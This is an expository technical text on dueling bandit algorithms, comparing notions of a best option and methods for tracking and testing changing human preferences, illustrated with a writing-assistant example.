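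Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, found that interleaving is more efficient than A/B testing when the relevance of the items affects whether users stop reading the list.

Side-by-side choices can also mislead. One Airbnb ranker gave up some likely bookings near the top of the list to serve a second goal. Users who saw only its results booked as often as before, but users who saw its results mixed with another ranker's preferred the other ranker's listings, so interleaving showed significant harm. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to pick candidates for A/B tests, and its engineers choose which rankers to compare. A dueling bandit algorithm would make that choice automatically.

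### One algorithm in full

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, developed an algorithm, RUCB, that needs only the existence of a Condorcet winner. Unlike earlier methods, it doesn't need to know in advance how many rounds there will be. It keeps a table of wins, where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times option $i$ has beaten option $j$. Each round $t$ has five steps:

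1. **Estimate optimistically.** For every pair, compute
$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}}.$$
The first term is the observed win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the pair meets more often. A pair that has never met gets a value above 1, and $u_{ii}$ is always ½.
2. **List the candidates.** Keep every option $i$ with $u_{ij} \ge \tfrac12$ against all others, since each of these could still be the Condorcet winner.
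3. **Choose a champion.** If only one candidate remains, it becomes the champion and also the *favourite*, a status it keeps until it drops off the list. If there are several, pick the favourite half the time and otherwise one of the rest at random. Without a favourite, all candidates are equally likely. If the list is empty, pick any option at random.
4. **Choose a challenger.** Pick the option $j$ with the highest $u_{jc}$ against the champion $c$. The champion meets itself only when no other option has an optimistic estimate above ½ against it.
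5. **Hold the duel** and add one to the winner's count.

Suppose that after 300 rounds each pair of writing styles has met 100 times, and each style has won exactly as often as expected. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the bonus is 0.17. Style C's optimistic estimate against B is 0.27, so C is no longer a candidate. Style B is still a candidate because its optimistic estimate against A is 0.57. If B becomes the champion, its challenger is A. If A becomes the champion, B and C tie as challengers at 0.57, and the algorithm picks one at random.

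At these win rates, B drops off the list once it has dueled A about $51\ln t$ times, or roughly 350 times by round 1,000. Because $\ln t$ keeps growing, the bonus for a pair that no longer duels also grows, and the algorithm eventually checks that pair again. These checks become rare, and A needs to duel B only about 120 more times between rounds 1,000 and 10,000.

### What the guarantee is worth

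Zoghi and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret at every time $T$ satisfies

$$R_T \;\le\; \hat C(\delta) + \sum_{j=2}^{K} \frac{2\alpha\,(\Delta_j + 4\Delta_{\max})}{\Delta_j^2}\,\ln T.$$

Here the constant $\alpha > \tfrac12$ sets the size of the bonus, $\Delta_j$ is the Condorcet winner's margin over option $j$, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest of these margins. The term $\hat C(\delta)$ depends on the matrix, on $\alpha$ and on the permitted chance of failure $\delta$, but not on $T$. The second term is larger when contests are close, and halving all the margins doubles it.

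For the three writing styles, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about $2{,}085 + 200\ln T$. After a million rounds the bound is 4,850, while a learner that never shows A loses 100,000. But no learner can lose more than 0.1 per round here, so the bound is informative only after about 42,000 rounds. A single user will never make that many comparisons, but a company can collect them from many users if it treats their preferences as one matrix.

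A matrix for $K$ options contains about $K^2/2$ unknown probabilities, but the part of the bound that grows with time sums over only $K-1$ options, because the algorithm doesn't need to estimate how the losing options compare with one another. Once A is the favourite, it is the champion at least half the time, so many of the algorithm's duels test A directly. Zoghi and colleagues' first version (2013) had no favourite, and its bound summed over all pairs.

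The researchers tested RUCB on sets of 16, 32 and 64 search rankers. They estimated the matrix from interleaved results with simulated clicks, then drew the duels from that matrix. After up to 4.5 million rounds, RUCB's average regret was less than half that of the best earlier algorithm they tested. They used $\alpha = 0.51$, for which $\hat C(\delta)$ would exceed $10^{200}$ even with three options, so the proof does not explain these good results. The matrix was fixed by design, so the tests don't show how RUCB would perform if users' preferences changed. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) later introduced an algorithm that matched the theoretical minimum for long-run regret and clearly outperformed existing ones in the paper's experiments.

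### What "best" means

Style A wins every direct contest, but B has the higher average win rate against the other two styles, $(0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 65\%$ compared with 60% for A. The option with the highest average win rate is the *Borda winner*. The two definitions give different winners here because B beats C much more often than A does.

Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users would choose it over the Borda winner if they saw both, however the two do against other options. The argument is convincing for a company that must settle on one style. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues for the Borda winner with a more extreme example, in which one option beats every other 51% of the time, while a second loses narrowly to the first but always beats the rest. A small error in the estimates could change which option appears to be the Condorcet winner, but the Borda winner has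 a wide lead. Researchers still work on both goals, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) presents algorithms for each.

The Borda winner always exists, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can find it by pitting each option against random opponents, but doing so with low regret is harder. For a fixed matrix, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) gives worst-case regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for the Borda winner and $\sqrt{KT}$ for the Condorcet winner. The example suggests that this is because B's lead over A comes entirely from duels with C, a poor style that the learner has to keep showing users to measure that lead.

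A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. Every style then loses to one of the others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points out that groups of people can produce cycles even when each member is consistent. If a third of users rank the styles A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each style beats the next with probability two thirds. But consistent users alone could not produce the cycle with probabilities of 0.7. Any consistent ranking satisfies at most two of the three relations, so the three probabilities could add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.1. At least some individuals must therefore have cyclic preferences.

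How often a Condorcet winner is missing depends on the data. One existed in more than 97% of random subsets of the 64 search rankers, but *Sparse Dueling Bandits* found none in another real search dataset. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) warns that algorithms designed for a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision without one. On the cycle, RUCB's list of candidates would end up empty, and the algorithm would keep picking champions at random.

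Their alternative is the *Copeland winner*, the option that beats the largest number of others. At least one always exists, but there may be several. In the cycle, all three styles tie with one win each. The Copeland score ignores margins, so a win with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with probability 0.99.

Dudík and colleagues propose the *von Neumann winner*, which is a way of choosing at random. It gives each option $a$ a probability $v_a$ such that

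$$\sum_a v_a\, p_{ab} \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every option } b.$$

In the cycle, showing each style a third of the time works, because the average win rate against any opponent is $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$. Such a mixture always exists, which follows from treating the duels as a game where two players each pick a style and the player whose style wins scores a point. The game is the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a random strategy that wins at least half the time on average.

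| Kind of winner | Criterion | Original matrix | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option more than half the time | A | None |
| Borda | Has the highest average win rate | B | All three tie |
| Copeland | Beats the most options | A | All three tie |
| von Neumann | Wins at least half the time on average against any option | A, always | Each style a third of the time |

The von Neumann winner also handles duplicates, which are common when many software settings produce the same behaviour. If the company adds an exact copy of B to the cycle, A has two wins and becomes the only Copeland winner. In the original matrix, adding two copies of B lowers B's average to 57.5%, and A becomes the Borda winner. No user's preferences have changed in either case. The von Neumann winner divides B's share among B and its copies. Its drawback for a writing assistant is that users would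 get a different style from one email to the next.

### Transitivity and the Bradley–Terry model

Much of the early theory avoided these problems by assuming that preferences are orderly. Yue and colleagues assume that the options can be ranked so that each one beats every lower-ranked option more than half the time. The margin of $i$ over $j$ is $\varepsilon_{ij} = p_{ij} - \tfrac12$. They also assume two conditions for any three options ranked $i$, $j$, $k$ from best to worst.

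*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires the margin between the best and the worst of the three to be at least as large as either of the other margins:

$$\varepsilon_{ik} \ge \max(\varepsilon_{ij}, \varepsilon_{jk}).$$

The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires it to be no larger than their sum:

$$\varepsilon_{ik} \le \varepsilon_{ij} + \varepsilon_{jk}.$$

Under these conditions, an algorithm can draw conclusions about pairs it has hardly compared. If A beats B and B beats C by a wide margin, A must beat C by at least that margin. Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, relies on both conditions and achieves expected regret of order $(K/\varepsilon_{12})\log T$, where $\varepsilon_{12}$ is the margin between the two best options. They prove that this is optimal up to a constant factor.

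The original matrix clearly ranks A above B and B above C, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, since 0.1 is less than 0.1 + 0.4. But it violates strong transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time. Real data often violate strong transitivity too, as did every set of search rankers in the RUCB experiments. An algorithm called Beat the Mean allows violations up to a factor $\gamma$, but its regret bound grows with $\gamma^7$. For the 64 rankers, Zoghi and colleagues put $\gamma$ at 47.3, which multiplies the bound by more than 500 billion.

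The Bradley–Terry model implies both conditions and a consistent ranking. It also implies a Condorcet winner unless the top scores are tied. An option with a higher score does better against every opponent, so the Condorcet and Borda winners are the same. The model therefore can't represent the original matrix. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 93% of the time, not 60%.

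The best Bradley–Terry fit of a reward function to comparisons makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, the option with the most wins overall, the Borda winner, gets the highest score. Fitted to the original matrix, the model scores B 0.15 higher than A and predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, although A wins 60% of their direct comparisons. An assistant trained to maximise this reward would write in style B.

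### Coherent preferences and stable preferences

RUCB makes the usual assumption that win probabilities are stationary. It relies on this assumption when it divides all of an option's wins over another by all their duels, which gives a duel from the first round as much weight as the latest one. The assumption applies to every pair of options in every round, including pairs of losing options.

How much damage a change does depends on which winner the learner is looking for. If B's chance of beating C falls from 0.9 to 0.7, A remains the Condorcet winner, but B's average drops to 55% and A becomes the Borda winner as well. If A's chance of beating B falls from 0.6 to 0.45, B becomes the Condorcet winner.

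Coherence and stability are separate properties of preferences. The cycle of 0.7 wins could hold for years, and those preferences would be stationary despite being cyclic. The user who first preferred longer drafts and later shorter ones did not have stationary preferences, but they satisfied the Bradley–Terry model and every transitivity condition in each round because she was choosing between only two options.

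A change in preferences over time can look like a cycle, because a bandit algorithm compares different pairs at different times. Suppose a user ranks the styles A, B, C in January and February and C, A, B in March. If the assistant compares A with B in January, B with C in February and C with A in March, the results will form a cycle, although her ranking was consistent in every month. An algorithm for cyclic preferences would treat all three styles alike, even though she now prefers C. To serve her well, the learner has to allow the preference matrix to change and aim for low dynamic regret.

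## Tracking the best option when preferences shift

A learner can have zero static regret and still show the wrong option half the time. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example in which option 1 wins every duel in the first half of a run and option 2 wins every duel in the second half. Suppose the run lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner shows only option 1 throughout. Compared with always showing option 2, it gains 0.5 per round in the first half and loses 0.5 per round in the second, for a total of zero. No fixed choice does better, so the learner's static regret is zero, even though it showed users the losing option for 5,000 rounds.

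An algorithm designed for fixed preferences reacts slowly to such a swap. With $\alpha = 0.51$, RUCB would have held 18 duels between the two options by round 5,000, and option 1 would have won them all. The next duel comes at about round 6,800, so RUCB shows only option 1 for 1,800 rounds after the swap. As long as option 1 keeps winning, the round number of each duel is about 1.6 times that of the previous one, so RUCB takes even longer to detect a later change.

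For duels, dynamic regret compares the learner with the Condorcet winner of each round. If $\Delta_t(k)$ is that winner's margin over option $k$ in round $t$, a learner that picks options $i_t$ and $j_t$ has

$$DR_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\Delta_t(i_t) + \Delta_t(j_t)}{2}.$$

The learner that always shows option 1 has a dynamic regret of 2,500. In the running example, an assistant that writes only long drafts has no static regret, because long drafts are the better fixed choice over all 100 comparisons. Its dynamic regret is 40 × 0.3 = 12.

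### Measuring how much preferences change

If preferences could reverse after every round, no learner could keep up, so every guarantee depends on the amount of change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measure it in two ways. Their bounds use $S$ for the number of stretches between switches, so three switches make $S = 4$. The total variation $V$ adds up the largest change in any win probability from one round to the next:

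$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{i,j} \big|p_{ij}^{(t)} - p_{ij}^{(t-1)}\big|.$$

$V$ is the better measure when changes are frequent but small. Suppose two of ten writing styles are almost equally good, and the probability that one beats the other switches between 0.49 and 0.51 every 100 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, $S$ is 100, but $V$ is only about 2.

### Saha and Gupta's algorithm

DEX3.S, their algorithm for changing preferences, runs two copies of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, against each other. Each copy chooses one of the two options in every duel:

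1. At the start, each copy gives every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, each copy turns its weights into probabilities,
$$p(k) = (1-\gamma)\frac{W(k)}{\sum_j W(j)} + \frac{\gamma}{K},$$
so that every option has at least a small chance.
3. Each copy draws an option at random from its probabilities, and the two options duel. The copy with the winning option gets a reward of $r = 1$ and the other gets 0.
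4. Each copy estimates a reward $\hat g(k)$ for every option, which is $(r+\beta)/p(k)$ for the option it drew and $\beta/p(k)$ for all others. Dividing by $p(k)$ compensates for drawing some options rarely.
5. The new weight of each option is
$$W(k)\,e^{\eta \hat g(k)} + \frac{e}{T}\sum_j W(j).$$

The last term in step 5 lets the algorithm adapt to change by ensuring that every option keeps at least about $1/T$ of the total weight. Without this term, the weight of an option that lost for a long time could become negligible, and the option could take very long to recover after it became the best.

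If the engineer knows $S$ and sets $\eta = \beta = \sqrt{S/(KT)}$, dynamic regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, up to logarithms. One would expect the same formula for a learner that started afresh at every switch, since each of the $S$ stretches lasts $T/S$ rounds on average and adds about $\sqrt{KT/S}$ to the regret. With $K = 10$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $S = 4$, the bound is about 632, ignoring constants, which is twice the 316 for preferences that never change. The theorem holds against any sequence of options with at most $S-1$ changes, so changes in the matrix that leave the winner in place don't increase $S$.

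The guarantee in terms of total variation is $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, again up to logarithms. It comes from dividing the run into blocks of $L$ rounds. Learning the best fixed option in every block adds about $T\sqrt{K/L}$ to the total regret, and the changes within blocks add at most about $LV$. Longer blocks reduce the first term and raise the second, and the two are equal at $L = (T\sqrt{K}/V)^{2/3}$, where each is $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For the two nearly equal styles, the blocks are about 630 rounds long and the guarantee is about 1,260, compared with 3,162 from $\sqrt{SKT}$. Saha and Gupta also proved that no algorithm can improve on either rate in the worst case, apart from logarithms.

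### Detecting changes and starting again

Both guarantees require the engineer to know the amount of change before the run starts. If the engineer doesn't know $S$, the same algorithm is only guaranteed a regret of order $S\sqrt{KT}$, or 1,265 in the example with four stretches. The $V$ guarantee likewise requires setting $\eta$ from $V$.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, distinguish passive methods, which give older observations less weight, from active ones, which try to detect a change and then discard earlier observations. One of their own algorithms, Beat the Winner Reset, works without knowing the number of changes or the length of the run. The current winner faces one challenger at a time, and the first to win a set number of duels is the winner for the next contest. That number grows each time the same option wins again and drops back when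 it loses, so a new best option can soon take over. If the best option at any time beats every other by a margin of at least 0.1, the first contest takes 67 wins and the tenth in a row takes 168. But the engineer has to know that smallest margin to set these numbers, and the guarantee covers only weak regret, which ignores the worse of the two options shown.

ANACONDA was the first algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee for the usual dynamic regret that doesn't need the amount of change in advance. It works as follows:

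1. Start an episode with all options in the set of good options.
2. In each round, pick two options at random from those in play, and use the result to update the estimated margins.
3. Remove an option if, over any period in the episode, another option's estimated lead over it adds up to more than chance would explain.
4. At random times, bring back all options for a while, because a removed option may have become the best. These replays vary in length, and long ones are rarer.
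5. If a replay exposes a good option as poor, remove it from the good set for the rest of the episode.
6. When the good set is empty, discard everything and start a new episode.

With high probability, the algorithm never removes the current Condorcet winner while it remains the winner, so the set can become empty only if the winner has changed. ANACONDA's dynamic regret is of order $K\sqrt{ST}$, up to logarithms, where $S$ again counts the stretches between changes of winner. In the example, this gives 2,000 instead of 632. The extra factor of $\sqrt{K}$ comes from exploring all pairs of options. ANACONDA still needs to know $T$, the length of the run.

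### Which shifts matter

Even a count of changes in the winner can be too pessimistic. If two styles are almost equally good and keep trading places, a learner that sticks with either one loses very little. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore adapted a stricter measure from ordinary bandits. An option has *significant regret* between rounds $s_1$ and $s_2$ if

$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2} \Delta_t(k) \ge \sqrt{K(s_2-s_1)}.$$

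A *significant shift* happens once every option has had significant regret over some period since the last such shift. Until then, at least one option stays safe to show. With ten options, the threshold for significant regret over 1,000 rounds is 100, or an average margin of 0.1 per round. Since no margin can exceed 0.5, a change that reverses within about 40 rounds can't be significant on its own.

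Ideally, regret would depend only on the number of significant shifts. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, proved that this is impossible if the only assumption is that every round has a Condorcet winner. Their construction has three options and two matrices. In the first matrix,

$$P^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5+\epsilon & 1 \\ 0.5-\epsilon & 0.5 & 0.5+\epsilon \\ 0 & 0.5-\epsilon & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

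option 1 narrowly beats option 2 and always beats option 3. The second matrix, $P^-$, exchanges options 1 and 3. A fair coin decides in every round which matrix applies. Option 2 is always within $\epsilon$ of the winner, so if $\epsilon$ is less than $1/\sqrt{T}$ it never has significant regret, and no significant shift ever happens.

The learner can't find out that option 2 is the safe one, because it doesn't see the coin, and every option beats every other exactly half the time when averaged over the two matrices. The results would look the same if option 3 were the safe one. A learner that settles on the wrong option loses 0.25 per round on average. Suk and Agarwal proved that every algorithm has a dynamic regret of at least $T/8$ in some case of this kind, or 1,250 in 10,000 rounds. This is consistent with the earlier guarantees, because the winner changes in about half of all rounds,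 which makes $\sqrt{SKT}$ larger than any possible loss.

The result reflects the definition of dynamic regret as much as the limits of learners. A user who behaved like this would have stationary preferences, since the probability of each answer is 0.5 in every round. Dynamic regret arises here only in comparison with someone who knows the outcome of every coin toss. A company that can't observe users' passing moods may lose little by failing to match that benchmark.

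### How transitivity helps

The construction works because option 1 can beat option 3 by 0.5 although each is within $\epsilon$ of option 2. The stochastic triangle inequality rules this out. A similar construction satisfies that inequality but violates strong stochastic transitivity, so a guarantee needs both conditions. Together they imply that for the winner $a^*$ and any options $b$ and $c$,

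$$\Delta(a^*, c) \le 2\,\Delta(a^*, b) + \Delta(b, c),$$

where $\Delta(x,y)$ is the margin of $x$ over $y$. If $b$ is close to the best and $c$ is close to $b$, then $c$ can't be far from the best. The learner can therefore judge an option without comparing it directly with a winner whose identity keeps changing.

Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, uses this property. In every duel, it compares one candidate with a random option from those not yet eliminated. Another option becomes the candidate once its estimated lead over the whole series of recent candidates is large enough. Replays and restarts work much as in ANACONDA. Because METASWIFT doesn't explore all pairs, its regret is of order $\sqrt{K\tilde L T}$, up to logarithms, where $\tilde L$ is the number of stretches between significant shifts. It doesn't need $\tilde L$ as an input. The guarantee covers Bradley–Terry preferences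 even if the scores change every round, but not the preferences among search rankers in the RUCB experiments, which violate strong transitivity.

Suk and Agarwal also ran simulations with ten options and 50,000 rounds, in which each change randomly reordered the options. The table gives the average dynamic regret over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter, for fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
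| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

The changes barely increase METASWIFT's regret, but when preferences are fixed, its regret is more than 20 times that of Interleaved Filter. If the only possibilities were fixed preferences and four changes, METASWIFT would have the lower expected regret when the chance of four changes was above about 21%. An engineer should therefore check how likely preferences are to change before choosing between the two.

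### A weighted Borda score

In their 2024 paper, Suk and Agarwal look for a guarantee with weaker assumptions. They define a *weighted Borda score*,

$$b_t(k, w) = \sum_j w_j\, p_{kj}^{(t)},$$

which is the average probability that option $k$ beats an opponent drawn with probabilities $w$. Equal weights give the ordinary Borda score. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, the amount by which an option falls short of the best score is exactly its margin of defeat against that winner. The learner doesn't know who the winner is, so the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each option as the possible opponent.

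This approach replaces the two transitivity conditions with one, which requires that in every round some option does at least as well against each opponent as any other option does. The losing options may beat one another in cycles. The condition still excludes the earlier example of three writing styles, because although A beats both B and C more often than not, B beats C more often than A does.

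The new guarantee is of order $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}S_{\text{approx}}^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. $S_{\text{approx}}$ counts the stretches during which some option's results against every opponent stay close to the current winner's. With ten options, "close" means within 0.22 after 10,000 rounds. If the winner changes every round but the styles are nearly equal, $S_{\text{approx}}$ can be 1, and the formula gives about 2,150. ANACONDA's formula gives 100,000, which is 20 times the largest possible loss.

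However, regret grows faster, with $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. For four clear stretches, the new formula gives a regret of about 3,400 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 for ANACONDA, and the gap widens in longer runs. The method is also slow. Its running time grows with $K^2T^2$, as ANACONDA's does, compared with $KT$ for DEX3.S.

For companies that want the Borda winner, the same framework gives the first optimal guarantee that doesn't require knowing how much preferences change. But a company has to decide which winner it wants, because Suk and Agarwal prove that no single algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for both, even if preferences never change. They leave open how to track a changing von Neumann winner, which would be the natural goal when preferences are cyclic.

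### How much this helps in practice

The evidence that these methods work comes from proofs and simulations. Saha and Gupta used random walks to generate win probabilities, and Suk and Agarwal's 2023 tests used artificial rankings, so neither set of tests shows how real preferences change. In Saha and Gupta's simulations, REX3, an older algorithm with no guarantee for dynamic regret, did almost as well as DEX3.S.

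The logarithms and constants omitted so far also matter. For the example with ten options, the logarithmic factor in the DEX3.S bound is about 14.5 if $\delta = 0.05$. This raises the bound from 632 to about 9,200, which is more than the 5,000 that any learner can lose in 10,000 rounds. If the unspecified constant in ANACONDA's rule for removing an option is 1, the threshold over the whole run is also about 9,200, while an option that wins every duel has an expected lead of 5,000. Suk and Agarwal tuned such constants on simulated data, and an engineer would have to do something similar.

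The same problem occurs with ordinary rewards. MASTER, from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), also tests for changes and restarts when it detects one. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) proved that these tests can't trigger for a considerable range of run lengths. MASTER's guarantee can still hold in such cases, because its bound can be larger than any possible loss and therefore true whatever the algorithm does.

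A larger obstacle is that people may change faster than they answer questions. If each stretch lasts $L$ rounds, the best possible guarantee is an average regret of about $\sqrt{K/L}$ per round. Always showing an option that loses to the winner by a margin of $\Delta$ costs $\Delta$ per round. The guarantee is therefore better than making no effort to track the winner only if

$$L > \frac{K}{\Delta^2},$$

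ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten styles and a margin of 0.1, each stretch would have to last 1,000 comparisons. A user who makes five comparisons a day would have to keep the same taste for 200 days. With two draft lengths and a margin of 0.3, 22 comparisons might be enough, so the user in the running example is a more promising case. A company that pools many users gets answers faster, but it can then track only changes that they share.

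*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) extends the theory to drift in the circumstances of each decision, rather than in a matrix of duels. In a simulation with ten users and five options, even the best algorithm that ignored both the drift and the users' preferences had about ten times as much regret as the paper's methods.

Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, replace the list of options with continuous settings, such as a parameter that controls how a language model picks its words. In each round, the learner compares two settings on opposite sides of its current choice and then moves towards the winner. If the best setting moves a total distance of $P_T$ and the range of settings has width $D$, dynamic regret is of order

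$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{1+P_T/D},$$

and the learner doesn't need to know $P_T$. The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that the loss is a convex function of the setting, and that the learner knows how strongly small differences in loss affect people's answers. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the two settings in a duel would also differ by at most 5% of the range, so a user might hardly be able to tell the two drafts apart.

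## Testing whether recorded preferences are stable

Methods that track a changing preference perform worse than simpler ones when the preference never changes, so an engineer should first find out whether it changes. Most datasets don't contain the information needed to check this. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that surveys used to teach AI systems people's moral preferences almost always ask each person only once. An engineer can't tell from one answer whether it reflects a firm view, a weak leaning or a random choice, so they have to plan the test before collecting the data.

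### Collecting answers that can reveal a change

The check needs only a few additions to ordinary data collection:

1. Store the respondent, the date, the exact wording and the order of the options with every answer. Otherwise a change in who responds, or in what the company asks, can look like a change of mind.
2. Ask each person some of the same questions again, with her earlier answers hidden. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of her items, with at least 20 others in between so that she can't rely on memory.
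3. Repeat some questions in the same session and others weeks later. Same-session repeats show how much her answers vary by chance. If she disagrees with herself more often after a month than after an hour, her preferences may have changed.
4. Swap the order of the options in some repeats and reword the question in others. The new wording must not add a criterion. "Is this response accurate and complete?" is a different question from "Is this response accurate?"
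5. Include a few questions with an obvious right answer. If she starts getting these wrong, she is probably tired or has stopped reading.
6. Compare early with late answers to the same questions, first for each person and then for everyone together.

In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at \$0.50 each adds \$250 to a budget of \$5,000. They also recommend repeating at least 15–20 items per person, so at a 5% rate each person has to judge 300–400 items. Even with 20 repeats, an estimate of one person's consistency has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way if she agrees with herself 68% of the time.

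The questions with obvious answers matter because people's performance can drop within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a public dataset in which each person labelled 200 images in a row. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first half and the second. Each image had a correct label, so the drop reflected more mistakes rather than a change in taste. In a preference dataset without such questions, researchers could mistake the same decline for a change in what people want.

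### Why a changed answer proves little

Suppose a person picks draft A with probability $p$ every time, whatever she answered before. She picks A twice with probability $p^2$ and B twice with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the chance that she gives the same answer both times is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

| Chance of picking A | Agreement on a repeat |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% |
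| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 98% |

A person who always has a 75% chance of choosing one option over another will contradict herself on 37.5% of repeats. If her probability of choosing it changes from $p$ to $q$ between the two occasions, the expected agreement rate is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. For the user of the writing assistant, whose probability of picking the longer draft fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected agreement rate is 32%.

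If someone chooses between two drafts with fixed probabilities, and each answer is independent, her expected rate of agreement with herself is at least 50%. A rate well below that is a sign that something changed between the first answer and the repeat, though it may only be the layout. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand draft agrees with herself 0% of the time if the engineer swaps the drafts on every repeat, so some repeats should keep the original order.

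*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of this kind. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%), the rate expected if participants had a fixed 80% chance of choosing one particular answer in each pair both times.

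The retest therefore neither shows that anyone's taste changed in those three days nor rules it out. The margin of error is about 11 points even if the 75 answers were independent, and there were no same-day repeats for comparison. A tie on the second occasion counted as a disagreement, so the true preferences may have been somewhat stronger than 80%.

The formula also applies to two people with the same preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which labellers comparing a language model's answers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Labellers who all preferred the same answers, and each picked them with probability 0.84, would agree about as often.

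### Testing the running example

The user picked the longer draft in 48 of her first 60 comparisons and in 8 of her last 40. If one fixed probability lay behind all 100 answers, the best estimate of it would be 0.56, and the difference between the two shares should be close to zero. A standard test divides the observed difference by its standard error under that assumption:

$$z = \frac{0.80-0.20}{\sqrt{0.56\times0.44\times\left(\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{40}\right)}} \approx 5.9.$$

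A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about three times in a billion, so one fixed probability does not fit the data. The earlier pooled fit showed a weak preference for long drafts, which the user did not have in either period.

This calculation splits the data at the true date of the change, which the engineer doesn't know. Splitting at the halfway point gives 40 of 50 against 16 of 50, and $z$ is still 4.8. The engineer could also try every possible date and keep the largest $z$, but the largest of many values tends to be high even when the preferences haven't changed. To allow for this, the engineer can shuffle the 100 answers many times and record the largest $z$ from each shuffle. If her preferences were stationary and her answers independent, the order of the answers wouldn't matter, and the largest $z$ in the real data would be typical of those from the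 shuffles.

The test also assumes her answers are independent, which they aren't if she partly repeats recent choices out of habit. But $z$ would fall below the usual threshold of 1.96 only if the 100 answers carried as little information as about 11 independent ones, so habit is an unlikely explanation here.

Smaller changes are easy to miss. If the user's probability had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 after 60 comparisons, the test would detect the fall only slightly more than half the time. About 80 answers from each period would raise the chance to 80%. Detecting the same fall by comparing rates of self-agreement would take about 250 repeats within one period and 250 that span the change. But repeats can reveal changes that cancel out across users. If half the users come to like longer drafts and the other half shorter ones, users will answer repeated questions differently than before even though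 the overall share stays the same.

### Tests for several questions at once

Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, extends the shuffling idea to people who answer the same set of questions many times. The test counts how many answers differ between every two rounds of questions. It then calculates how much these counts vary and whether they grow with the time between the rounds. It shuffles each question's answers among the rounds and repeats the calculation, 100,000 times in Birnbaum's analysis. If the person's taste changed gradually, rounds close together should be more alike in the real data than in the shuffled data.

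Birnbaum applied this to an experiment in which 18 people chose between the same ten pairs of gambles 20 times. Eight people deviated significantly on at least one of the two measures; chance alone would produce about one per measure. The person with the clearest change chose one type of option in 21 of the first 40 answers but only 15 of the remaining 160. Critics replied that the data pass an older test of the same assumptions and that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's tests is unknown. Birnbaum also describes the variance measure as a joint test of stationarity and independence, so a significant result doesn't show which one failed.

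The time measure also works for the single question in the running example. Neighbouring answers differ about 32% of the time, and answers at least 60 comparisons apart differ 68% of the time.

When most questions appear only once, an engineer can fit a separate model to each session and check how often the models make the same prediction. Models fitted to few answers disagree even when the preferences are stable, so this comparison needs a baseline. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a respondent who applied one rule without error, and models fitted to different sessions agreed only about 89% of the time. For the real participants in their larger study, agreement was 80–83%, depending on the type of model. More than half of the disagreement therefore came from the small number of answers, and random error may account for some of the rest.

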